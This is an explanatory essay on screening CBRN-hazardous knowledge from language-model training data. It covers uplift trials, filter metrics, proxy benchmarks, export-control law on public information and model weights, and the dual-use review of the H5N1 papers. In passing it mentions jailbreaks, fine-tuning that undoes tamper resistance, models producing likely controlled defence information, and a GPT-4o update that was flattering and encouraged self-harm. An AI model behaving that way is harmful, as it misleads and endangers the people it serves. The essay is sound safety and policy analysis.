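# Filtering hazardous knowledge from AI training data when the hazard depends on context

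## Why the danger of a document depends on context

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected material from the text on which a developer is about to train a language model. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the words so far. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building one, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web. After each small batch, a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make its predictions slightly better. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the parameters come to encode facts and methods that nobody chose to put there. Later stages use far less data and mostly shape how the model answers, including which requests it refuses.

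Some hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has legitimate uses but can also be used to cause harm. Developers worry most about knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A filter is a program that scores each training document separately for how likely it is to contain the unwanted material, and discards those above a set threshold. The model trains on the rest.

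Developers could instead let the model learn everything and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change afterwards. Users also keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past refusals. EleutherAI, a group that studies and releases open models, argues in its post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that never learned a subject is unlikely to be much help with it, even if all its refusals fail.

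This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and can withdraw it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because people already had copies and were downloading it more than three million times a month. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Ignorance*, the research paper behind EleutherAI's post, that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing techniques for making models resist tampering.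 If the model never had the knowledge someone wants, that person must find the material and train the model on it.

### What lies outside the document

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their filter with three sentences. The filter keeps "Albert Camus was a French-Algerian philosopher" without further inspection because it contains nothing on their list of suspect terms. "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens" contains a listed word, so a trained classifier scores it, and the filter keeps it because the score is low. "The steps needed to create a pathogen include..." contains the same word but scores high, so the filter removes it.

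A bare word search would have treated the public-health advice and the opening of a set of instructions alike. A classifier can tell them apart by the words around "pathogen", so a filter can handle context inside a document, at least in easy cases like these. Context outside the document is harder to handle. The unfinished sentence about creating a pathogen might open a lecture for vaccine researchers, a chapter in a history of arms control or an actual set of directions. Even the complete text would not show who will read it, what that person could find elsewhere, or which other texts they have. Casper and colleagues list the "inherently contextual nature of harmfulness" among the reasons why selecting training data at scale is deceptively difficult.

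The danger of a document depends partly on the reader's intent and skill. One person can use a page on how a virus spreads to plan a vaccination campaign and another can use it to plan harm, and the reader's intent can't be determined from the text. A specialist paper may be opaque to a beginner but valuable to an expert, while an introductory manual is more useful to the beginner, so there may be no single ranking of documents from safe to dangerous that holds for all readers. A developer who filters pretraining data must still make one decision about each document for all of the model's future users.

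Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much a lack of skill prevents people from using hazardous information. Many point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people hold but struggle to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) argue that the term covers both routine manual skills, which take weeks to learn, and the ability to diagnose unfamiliar failures, which takes years. They conclude that inexperience is a weaker barrier than people assume. They base this on their own laboratory experience and on the large numbers of students and amateurs who learn basic skills, so it is an informed argument rather than a measured result. A model can also help a well-funded group a good deal even if it helps a beginner little. The developer Anthropic was considering well-resourced threat actors when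 it judged, in June 2026, that its Mythos 5 model could significantly help them if it had no safeguards.

### Uplift, and the trials that measure it

The hazard of a document also depends on how easy it is to find elsewhere. If a search engine returns a page in seconds, keeping that page out of a training set does little to hinder a determined reader. Researchers therefore ask about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other sources they already have. Uplift depends on the model, the user and those other sources.

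Under this definition, public information can still be hazardous. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may save its user the time and judgement needed to turn scattered public facts into a coherent plan. Amazon ran their study on one of its models before release and published it in July 2026. It is the most recent large comparison of non-experts using AI with non-experts using only the internet. The 527 participants had little or no training in the relevant field. One group wrote plans with web search alone, another had the model from the start, and a further group used web search on one day and revised the result with the model on the next. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

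The researchers counted uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Uplift met that test in the radiological domain but not in the chemical, biological or nuclear domains. Amazon then changed the model's training and content moderation, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

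Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain, yet in most domains the plans were not materially better than those from people with a search engine. This matters for filtering because a filter scores text, and expert-quality text does not necessarily provide uplift.

Gupta and colleagues graded written plans that nobody carried out. The best evidence on hands-on work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that stand in for work with viruses. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of the time. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Too few people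 succeeded for the trial to detect a modest effect. The researchers' later pooled estimate was also imprecise, at a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The people with AI did tend to get further through the intermediate steps.

The results were different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The design was looser than the laboratory trial's, with ten participants alternating between the two conditions in a fixed order and most of the others doing a single task each. Still, the 95% range is 2.63 to 6.87, so the difference is hard to attribute to chance. The models working alone often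 outperformed the novices using them, so the participants were not getting the models' full benefit.

A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), takes the contrast to indicate that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A reanalysis of the laboratory trial weakens that interpretation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one task, participants had to make a choice before any bench work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, of whom 12 went on to succeed. Judging by what people used in their last attempt, only 29 had a combination that could have worked, which puts the success rate at the bench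 as high as 41%, not 21%. Bad advice from the models therefore accounts for some of what looked like poor bench skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so the null result of 2025 is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

The baseline for measuring a model's uplift also changes. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the AI company compared novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, another AI model. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help, but the sample was too small for statistical significance. The comparison is reasonable for a company that wants to know what its own release adds, but it means that a model's measured uplift can fall merely because someone else has released a similar model, even if neither model's abilities have changed.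 Good trials are also slow. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped run a randomised trial of this kind, says that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules and proposes a new round every six months.

All of these trials tested whole models against a comparison group that had only the internet or, in Reflection's case, a different model. None of them measured what any particular training document contributed, which is what a filter's designer would most like to know.

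### Counting a filter's mistakes

Designers fall back on labels. Experts or other models mark a sample of documents as hazardous or harmless, and the designers check the filter against the marks. A harmless document that the filter removes is a false positive; a hazardous one that it keeps is a false negative. Precision is the share of removed documents that are truly hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes. The F1 score combines them into one number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean:

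F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, 1,000 of a million documents are hazardous, and a filter removes 5,000 documents, 900 of them hazardous. Recall is 90%, precision is 18% and F1 is 0.30. The filter removes only about 0.4% of the harmless documents, but harmless documents are so common that they make up more than four fifths of what it removes. With a higher threshold, the filter removes 800 documents, 600 of them hazardous. Precision rises to 75%, recall falls to 60% and F1 more than doubles, to 0.67, even though the filter now misses 400 hazardous documents instead of 100.

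The better setting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which F1 does not measure. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter, and their stricter version discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents based only on whether they contained listed terms.

Precision and recall are well defined only if every document has a correct label. Two experts who imagine different readers, or who disagree about what a search engine already turns up, will label the same page differently, so a filter's measured precision will depend on whose labels are used.

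Researchers also need to check whether the trained model lacks the knowledge they tried to remove, and they mostly use a proxy test for this. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons. Its biology part has about 1,200 questions with four options each, so guessing yields about 25%. Subject experts designed it to cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but borders on dangerous work. A researcher can train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, give both the test, and attribute the difference in scores to the filter.

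Researchers use material close to the dangerous knowledge, rather than the dangerous knowledge itself, so that they can be open about their work. EleutherAI explains that because the WMDP questions and the accompanying papers are not unsafe, its researchers could be fairly transparent about their data and results, which other groups can then check. Nobody could responsibly be as open with the dangerous material. The drawback is that a low WMDP score shows only that a model lacks knowledge of the neighbouring material, and one has to assume that it lacks the dangerous knowledge too. A high test score also doesn't establish uplift. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong results on biology benchmarks, but those models made no significant difference to how many people finished the work.

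### Documents in combination

The remaining kind of context is the other documents in the training data, and neither a better label nor a better test accounts for it. Two papers that are each harmless may together allow a dangerous conclusion that neither contains. Officials who handle government secrets have long had rules for such compilations. Pretraining also compiles documents, since every document that passes the filter adjusts the same parameters. Redundancy makes filtering less effective too, because removing a page achieves little if a dozen unremarkable pages together contain the same content.

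Casper and colleagues cite experiments on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts scattered across its training data to reach a conclusion stated in none of them. They list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge, in practical settings, from benign data that a filter has approved. If they can, a filter that judges documents one at a time could label every document correctly and the finished model could still be hazardous, because the hazard would come from combining documents.

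## How export controls treat information that is already public

Before any program can score a document, someone has to decide which subjects count as hazardous. Export-control law is an obvious place to look for a list. Governments list the goods that companies need a licence to export, and the lists also cover the technical information needed to make those goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to dual-use items, and the State Department applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to weapons and other defence articles.

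Sharing information can count as an export even if the information never crosses a border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay from June 2026, describes the "deemed export", in which a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States may be treated as having exported it to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Questions and Answers*, guidance that accompanied the regulations in 2011, advised a professor that consulting for a foreign maker of tiny electronic devices would quite possibly require a licence, because applying personal knowledge abroad counts as exporting it.

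The controls reach a long way, then, but both sets of regulations exempt most of what the public can already read.

### The American test

The main exemption from the EAR is in section 734.7. The current text (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*) excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR if it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

The test starts with classification. A secret document that leaks onto a website is still secret, so the leak does not exempt it.

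The information must also be available to the public, for example through a subscription that anyone can buy, a public library, an open conference or a public website. A manuscript submitted to a journal also qualifies if the author intends it to become public upon acceptance. Even a pamphlet with a dozen readers can qualify, as long as they are free to pass the information on. A confidentiality agreement removes that freedom, so a manual given to customers under one does not qualify, even if it reaches thousands of them.

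A companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), exempts some results that nobody has published yet. It covers research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A sponsor may still check a draft for trade secrets or delay it briefly to protect a patent. If the researchers or their company decide to keep the results to themselves, those results become subject to the EAR. The legal status of the same text can therefore depend on a decision or agreement that does not appear in it.

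The last step is to check for exceptions. The EAR has two, for certain encryption software and for certain firearm files.

The ITAR exemption is narrower. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the ITAR definition of "public domain", which lists specific channels such as bookshops, libraries, patents, conferences in the United States and fundamental research at American universities. Unlimited release by any other route counts only after the responsible government department approves it. An engineer who posts a drawing on a personal website may have published it under the EAR without putting it in the public domain under the ITAR.

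Other countries have a similar exemption. About forty states coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose General Technology Note exempts technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The European Union's dual-use list includes the same note. "Basic scientific research" is narrower than the American category because it excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. That limit was at issue when the Dutch government required an export licence for a paper on H5N1 bird flu.

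### Why governments leave public information alone

According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the exemptions exist because controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and public debate. The Bureau cited futility to explain why published patents are exempt even if using them costs money. Anyone can copy a patent from the public record and republish it, so no export control could deny access.

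In the 1980s, the main concern about export controls was that they would hinder research. American officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting Western technology for military use, some of it from universities. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

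President Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, drew on that finding. It set a federal policy of leaving the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control over federally funded research, agencies were to use classification, and to decide whether it was appropriate before awarding the grant. They could restrict unclassified work only as statutes provided. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in Physics Today, welcomed the directive as a milestone after nine years of argument. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was more cautious and pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

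Neither reason for the exemption applies neatly to training data. The futility argument fits a foreign state whose specialists can read the journals, but it is weaker for a beginner who would never have found the article. An export ban would harm science by stopping researchers from sending papers to colleagues abroad, whereas a filter leaves the papers in the library and limits only what the model knows. That limit has drawbacks too, but they differ from those of an export ban. The exemption is therefore poor evidence that filtering public material is pointless or would damage research.

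An exemption does not mean that regulators consider the information safe. In the 2011 guidance, a university scientist wanted to describe unpublished work on engineered ceramics to a Chinese visitor. The Bureau answered that this probably needed no licence, but that the scientist should assume someone would later debrief the visitor about anything of military value. It also offered to arrange a conversation with government experts.

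### Files that are ready to use

The firearm exception covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism). It applies only to material posted online in an electronic format ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment. Such a file remains subject to the EAR no matter how many people have downloaded it. A written description of the same manufacturing process can still qualify as published.

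The encryption exception keeps certain published encryption software under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It does not apply to object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) if that code is publicly available and the matching source code meets further conditions. The exception applies only to software, so it does not cover a textbook chapter on how a cipher works.

The regulation gives no reasons for either exception. One plausible reading is that a ready-to-use file saves its user the skilled work that a description would still require, and that here this matters more than the fact that the file is public. This is the most useful idea in the section for a filter designer, because completeness and format can be judged from the document alone. A classifier could remove finished, machine-ready material and keep explanations. This would give only partial protection,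 because language models can write code and may be able to turn a learned description into the kind of file that the filter removed.

### What the regulators once advised about databases

A training set resembles a commercial database in that someone has gathered public items and made them easier to use. The Bureau's 2011 guidance dealt with such databases directly, but it is now of historical interest because it applied a price test that the definition adopted in 2016 omits.

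Under the old test, a company could sell technical databases abroad without a licence if its price did no more than cover production and distribution. A consultancy that spent about $500 producing a manual on chip factories and sold it for about $15,000 needed a licence. But the price did not matter if the same information was also in a library open to the public. The Bureau acknowledged that electronic services could be expensive because vendors add value by "retrieving and organizing information in a useful way", but this added value did not bring the information back under export control.

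The Bureau thus recognised that people who need public facts will pay to have them organised, but it still considered only whether each fact was public. Secrecy rules for collections instead consider the facts together. The guidance also concerned databases, which return only the items put into them, whereas a language model can combine those items.

### Applying the test to a web corpus

Most pages in a web crawl would pass the test, because the EAR requires little more than posting on a site that anyone can visit. The rest would be leaked classified documents, weapons data posted without the approval the ITAR requires, machine-ready firearm files, some encryption software, and any private material the developer obtained under a confidentiality agreement. A developer who removed exactly what the law still controls would delete files for printing gun parts but keep every openly published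 paper on making a virus more dangerous.

If the developer instead ignored the exemption and used the control lists as a catalogue of risky subjects, the filter would remove far too much. Just Security's article notes that the two sets of regulations together cover aerospace, defence, advanced manufacturing and emerging technologies, and argues that blocking all of it in a model's answers would cripple the model. The controls also depend on who receives the information, and a developer filtering a corpus has no recipient to consider. The same transfer may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada but be illegal for a Russian in Russia. Classifying a single item can take experts hours. The lists may remind specialists which technologies governments worry about, but the specialists would still have to decide which texts on those technologies are hazardous.

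A model trained only on exempt documents can also give answers that are not exempt. The article's legal grounds are that a model may combine scattered public facts into controlled information that no source contained, and that a reply to one user is not a publication to the world. The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, worked with an ITAR specialist to test models from four leading American developers. In response to plain questions, without jailbreaks, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of defence article.

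The result is a proof of concept. The Institute did not build anything to check the answers, and it has withheld the categories to avoid providing a roadmap. Withholding them also prevents others from repeating the test. If the legal analysis is right, a developer cannot tell from the legal status of a model's training documents whether its answers are export-controlled.

### Obscure documents and famous ones

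The export test has only two outcomes, but documents vary widely in how easy they are to find. Under the Bureau's old advice, an author could send an unpublished doctoral thesis abroad without a licence if the university library kept it on open shelves with a catalogue entry. If the library did not make it readily available, the author needed a licence unless the work qualified as fundamental research. A thesis with one catalogued copy in one library therefore had the same status as a web page that appears first in search results.

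A government with embassies and a research budget can easily retrieve that copy of the thesis, while a novice may never learn that it exists. Measures of uplift are meant to capture this difference, but the export test does not account for it.

The sharp line makes sense for export controls because exporters face civil penalties even for unintentional violations, so they need to know beforehand what is allowed. If the rule depended on how hard information is to find, the result would vary between searchers and change as search engines improved. A developer choosing training data risks no penalty over a borderline page and can make a graded judgement. The objection therefore applies more strongly to using the rule for filters than to the rule itself.

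Just Security's article points to a part of export law that does take alternative sources into account. The EAR's foreign-availability provisions let the Bureau relax a control when buyers can get a comparable item from another country. Officials assess those cases individually, which would be impossible for millions of web pages. Still, the principle suggests that filtering might do the most good where a document is the only accessible account of a technique, even though the law treats that document as just as "published" as a fact repeated on a thousand sites.

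### Model weights at the end of 2026

A company can also export a trained model by sending a file of its weights, the learned parameters. In January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau reasoned that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that might help non-experts produce weapons.

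The new entry, 4E091, covered closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer had not published. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, it applied to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. Although the Bureau's example concerned training data, the threshold depended only on the amount of computation, so removing every weapons-related document from a model's training data would not have changed the licence its developer needed.

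Open-weight models were outside the control. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the provision that tied this exclusion to the definition of "published" in section 734.7, and argues that the exclusion made the rule largely symbolic. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that the rule did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. A government would not try to control weights that are already public because the effort would be futile, but a developer's freedom to publish them in the first place comes from a broader principle. The Bureau stated in its old guidance that the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public.

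The control on closed weights never took practical effect. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) records that the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and told officials not to enforce it. But the announcement did not repeal the rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised that the original rule was still legally in effect.

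On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Khawam (2026) recounts this in the Harvard Law Review essay *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and doubts that Commerce had the authority, since a user who sends a prompt receives an answer but not the weights.

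The Bureau's past practice supports that doubt. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that the Bureau historically did not treat foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export if they could not download it. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

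The formal repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips and data centres that took effect on 19 November. The rule deleted entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms. The control list has had no entry for model weights since then.

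Closed weights can still fall under the general rules. According to the Harvard essay, giving someone access to them would probably count as releasing technology, and whether that requires a licence depends on the recipient, the destination and the intended use. Published weights remain exempt, as they were under the 2025 rule. The EAR therefore do not require a licence to release an open-weight model to the public, whether or not its developer filtered the training data.

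## How reviewers judge research that could be misused

Export law mostly depends on whether information is public, not on how dangerous it is. Universities, research funders and journals have tried to judge the danger itself, one project or manuscript at a time, mainly in the life sciences. Unlike any filter, their reviewers have weeks to think, can ask authors questions, and sometimes get advice from intelligence agencies, but they still often disagree about the same piece of work.

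### What the American definition asks

In 2004 the US National Research Council introduced the term "dual use dilemma" for beneficial research whose results someone could misuse (Imperiale and Casadevall, *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, 2015). Much of biology fits that description, so officials needed a narrower category, which they called "dual use research of concern", or DURC. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) describes DURC as a small but important subset of biological research.

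ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the preparedness office of the US health department, uses a 2012 federal policy's definition of dual use research of concern. The University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* gives more of the wording. Life-science research meets the definition if the knowledge or physical products it yields could be "directly misapplied" to do harm. Reviewers judge whether such results can be "reasonably anticipated" "based on current understanding", and don't need to be certain that the work will produce them. The misuse must also pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences, for example to public health, agriculture or national security.

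Each of the quoted phrases depends on something outside the research itself. "Reasonably anticipated" requires a forecast, often before anyone has done the experiment, and the forecast depends on who makes it. "Directly misapplied" depends on how many steps lie between the result and the harm, which varies with the reader. A well-equipped plant laboratory might be a few steps from misusing a study of how long a crop disease survives in soil, while most readers could do nothing with it. An earlier version of the definition, reproduced in Science Editor's *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research*, had "directly misapplied by others", which makes it clearer that the phrase is about the reader and not the author. "Based on current understanding" means that the verdict can change as the science advances, even if the paper stays the same.

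The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall concluded that the dual-use label had failed at its purpose of clearly identifying research that might need extra scrutiny. Scientists may not agree on what the label means. When the National Academies surveyed life scientists about their experience with dual-use research, the committee in charge noted that the term had several definitions and was not certain that respondents knew the official one.

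### The H5N1 papers

The case that tested these ideas began in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a meeting in Malta that his group had made an H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets as a model for transmission between people. The US government had funded this work and related work by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), which advises the US Congress, the results might improve preparation for a pandemic but might also make a deadly strain more likely to reach people, by accident or on purpose.

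The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, was the first body to rule on the papers. In December 2011 it advised the authors and the two journals, Science and Nature, to publish the general conclusions but withhold the details. The National Academies quote its reasoning in *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, which was that the details would help "some person, organization or government" to develop similar viruses for harmful purposes. The board was therefore concerned with a particular context, a capable reader with bad intentions. According to the same report, many security experts and scientists objected for a different reason, because they thought the experiments were unsafe. Cutting details from a paper does not prevent a laboratory accident, so people who agreed that the work was dangerous could still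 disagree about whether editing the text would help.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers and public-health officials in Geneva. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no quick way to pass withheld details to the people who needed them. They were thinking mainly of laboratories in countries where bird flu was circulating, which might use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in the virus.

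The NSABB then reversed itself and cleared both papers on 30 March, as CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reports. The board was unanimous about Kawaoka's revised paper and split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's. It said the revised papers did not appear to give information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowledge of the mutations might improve surveillance. The texts had changed somewhat, and the board had also changed its view of their benefits. The US government had published its first general policy on overseeing such research only the day before, so the board had done most of its work on the case without one.

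The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise, and it saw an export licence as the only instrument available, according to slides from a 2015 talk in Geneva posted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* explains that European Union rules required export controls for applied research in the life sciences, but not for fundamental research. Sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU, including to Science, an American journal, therefore required a licence. The American rules would probably have exempted the manuscript as fundamental research intended for publication.

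In a letter to parliament in March 2012, the Dutch government set out four options: publishing the paper in full for everyone, in full for a restricted group, in part, or not at all. It expected the researchers and journals to hold off on publishing until there was a decision. Fouchier said in April that he would submit the paper without a licence, which risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He eventually applied for one under protest.

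Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, granted the licence on 27 April, four days after a closed meeting in The Hague. The ministry, quoted by KFF, a health-policy organisation, said it required a licence because of the risk that the virus and the research "could be used for the wrong purposes". In the letter announcing the decision, part of the Dutch government's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), Bleker told parliament that he had taken the NSABB's positive advice into account. The government could have stopped the paper, but it relied partly on an American panel to decide whether it should. That September, in another letter in the same file, ministers acknowledged that they had no policy on dual-use research at any stage, from the grant application to publication.

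Erasmus went to court over the principle. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government, because publishing without a licence would have broken European rules on the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). The judges were applying a law on weapons proliferation, so they did not weigh the paper's benefits against its risks as the NSABB had. The ruling also meant that similar Dutch studies would need permits in future, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. Arms Control Law explains that the appeal judges saw no live dispute for the lower court to have heard, since Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. After more than three years, nobody had a binding answer on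 whether a scientist needs a licence to publish this kind of research.

### The milk-supply paper

The H5N1 experiments produced new results. In 2005, officials and editors had clashed over a paper assembled from public sources. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had modeled mathematically how a deliberate contamination of the American milk supply might unfold and which precautions would limit it. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences was about to publish the paper when the US health department asked the journal not to, calling it a road map for terrorists.

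The journal delayed the paper, sent representatives to meet government officials, and then published it. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, argued in an accompanying editorial that anyone could already find the critical information online and that publication would help the country protect itself, but the department still disagreed.

Both sides had read the same manuscript and had access to the same references. The department worried that combining the facts into a single analysis might help an attacker. The editors compared the paper with what an attacker could already find, and gave weight to the possibility that dairy companies and regulators might act on it. Scoring this paper with a filter would require the same choice, made without information about whether the precautions had since been adopted.

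### How rarely journals refuse a paper

Such disputes are unusual. In an online survey of 127 chief editors of life-science journals in 27 countries, 11 had experience with biosecurity review, and none reported ever refusing a submission on biosecurity grounds. About three quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider the risk.

A second survey, reported in the Environmental Health Perspectives article *One Study, Two Paths*, had similar results. Resnik and colleagues contacted a random sample of 400 life-science journals, and 155 responded. Of those, 7.7% (about 12 journals) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% (about nine) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use without having heard the term. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant running two kinds of peer review.

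These figures fit the idea that clearly worrying papers are a tiny share of the literature, but they don't show that nearly all submissions were harmless. An editor who has never heard of dual-use research will not flag any, and so few editors had carried out a review that the absence of refusals is weak evidence. More than half of the journals in the second survey did not reply, and those that did may have been more interested in the issue. Both surveys are more than a decade old.

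Publishers have since written more explicit rules. Under Springer's *Dual Use Research of Concern* policy, the benefit of publishing must outweigh any risk. Editors may send a manuscript for a separate peer review of its dual-use risk, decline it if the risk outweighs the benefit, and correct, retract or remove a paper that is already published. Removing a paper does little once other people have copies. A rejected author can also try another journal, which is one reason to review research earlier, when researchers apply for funding.

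### How far experts agree

The 12-to-6 vote on Fouchier's paper gives a rough idea of how far experts can differ on a hard case. Two members picked at random would have agreed about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though they were specialists who had read the same manuscript and discussed it together. The vote on Kawaoka's paper was unanimous. Two votes can't establish a general rate of agreement, and journals and governments send such panels only difficult cases. Auditors have checked government secrecy reviewers more systematically, though on a different kind of decision.

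Reviewers are likely to disagree partly because they have to compare unlike things. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, call weighing risks and benefits probably the most complicated part of carrying out the 2012 policy, and find it curious that the process had received so little attention. The risk depends on what unknown people might do, and the benefit often depends on later research. Reviewers who agree on every fact in a paper may still reach different conclusions because they disagree about who is likely to attack or what vaccine is likely to result.

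Some institutions have tried to give reviewers more structure. *Dual-Use Quickscan* presents a web-based tool for assessing the dual-use potential of life-science research. *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research* describes a joint committee that Germany's main research funder and its national academy have run since 2014. The committee issues recommendations on security-relevant research and helps universities apply them. A shared set of questions should at least stop reviewers from overlooking a risk, but they still have to decide how much weight to give it.

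### From a list of pathogens to a judgement of risk

American policy has moved back and forth over how much of this judgement to replace with lists. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued in May 2024, defined two categories of research. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* explains that research was in Category 1 only if it involved an agent or toxin on an official list and researchers could reasonably anticipate one of several outcomes, such as increased transmissibility. Anyone can check whether an agent is on the list, but judging the likely outcomes still requires a forecast. Category 2 covered work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, as in the H5N1 case.

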